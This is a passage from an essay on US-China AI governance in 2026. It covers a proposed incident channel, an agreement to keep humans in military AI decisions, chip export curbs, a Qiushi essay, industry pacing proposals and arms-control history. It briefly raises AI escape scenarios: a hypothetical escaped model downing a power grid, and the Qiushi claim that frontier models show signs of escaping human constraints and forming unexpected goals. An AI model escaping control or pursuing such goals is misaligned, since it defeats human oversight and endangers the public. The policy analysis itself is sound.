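The channel could change incentives a little. For example, a government whose power grid fails because of an escaped Chinese model has less reason to assume it was attacked if Beijing has already warned it of the escape. The effect depends on each side using the channel, and a rival can learn something about the sender's progress from a warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be more useful than the channel.

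After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. Without a way to check, the agreement is a statement of intentions. Both governments may keep to it anyway, because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. President Eisenhower faced a similar choice when he authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons without waiting for him if the Soviets invaded. This allowed a faster response, but he knew that someone far down the chain of command might do something foolish.

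Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting gave little more detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

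The most concrete step that week went in the other direction. On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The restrictions change incentives immediately by making training more expensive. They may slow a rival whose models could be dangerous, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But they may also convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep it behind permanently, which is the fear behind a preventive attack. Analysts who spoke to CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip curbs among the tests facing a fragile détente.

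### The Qiushi essay

On the same day, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. It said no country could handle such risks alone. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who also noted that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and that it does not call for slowing down.

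The essay is evidence about China's incentives, though it does not directly change any. In the models of a moratorium, a state holds back if it thinks uncontrolled AI would be much worse than defeat. American officials who doubted that anyone senior in Beijing thought this way now have a reason to reconsider. They also have a reason to distrust the essay, since a government that is behind would benefit from persuading the one ahead to slow down, whether or not it was worried itself.

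Qing Yuan blames the lack of trust on "certain countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The essay's closing part, republished as Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable global AI governance system"), proposes that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Officials who have worked together on floods may find it easier to talk about dangerous models. But this order leaves the most dangerous subjects until last, and AI may develop faster than states learn to trust each other.

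### Calls for pacing and global rules

Some of the strongest calls for restraint in the United States came from the AI industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei wrote that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities. He wanted evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards among democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Ferguson, *AIpocalypse Now*, 2026). Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call, but Trump and Xi rebuffed it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

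Amodei's more detailed plan in November included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman then proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Both proposals are only statements of intent until a law or a binding agreement enforces them. A company that waited alone would lose customers, and a country that did so might lose much of its lead of only months.

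The companies also have their own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect established companies. Krasodomski (2026) argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not let it become an excuse for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

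Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It may make hiding an incident more damaging to a company's reputation, but it does little to change the contest between the leading states, since neither the United States nor China signed.

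Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. This too is a statement of intentions. Independent oversight could change incentives if it could detect cheating, but Guterres can't impose it, and Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier.

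### Is cooperation with an enemy urgent or unsafe?

In Stafford and colleagues' model, greater hostility between states never makes the race safer and often makes it much more dangerous. Enemies are also more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. On this view, enemies need agreements more than friendly states do, because friendly states would probably be careful anyway.

The opposing argument is that an enemy will exploit cooperation. It can use a list of data centres to choose targets, cut its safety measures while the other side keeps its word, or use talks to gain time. Jervis's conditions support this caution, because a state should be more reluctant to cooperate when its rival can do it more harm by cheating.

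The harm from cheating depends on the agreement. In the earlier example of a common safety standard, a state that kept its word while its rival cheated by the most profitable amount would still be better off than in an open race, getting about 0.28 instead of 0.20. It would fare worse if the rival were hiding an entire project that could bring a permanent advantage, or planning an attack.

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed partly because of this fear. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which would have put nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international organisation. Hatz reviews research that attributes the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom she cites, conclude that the Soviet Union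 saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the superpowers could later agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because by then each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

The United States and China do not yet share such an understanding about AI. If the United States waited for one, it might come only after a serious accident, or after China had caught up and the United States had less to offer. But if Washington proposed strict limits while it was clearly ahead, Beijing could see them as another Baruch Plan. An incident channel avoids most of this problem because it doesn't fix either country's position in the race, and each government decides what to reveal.
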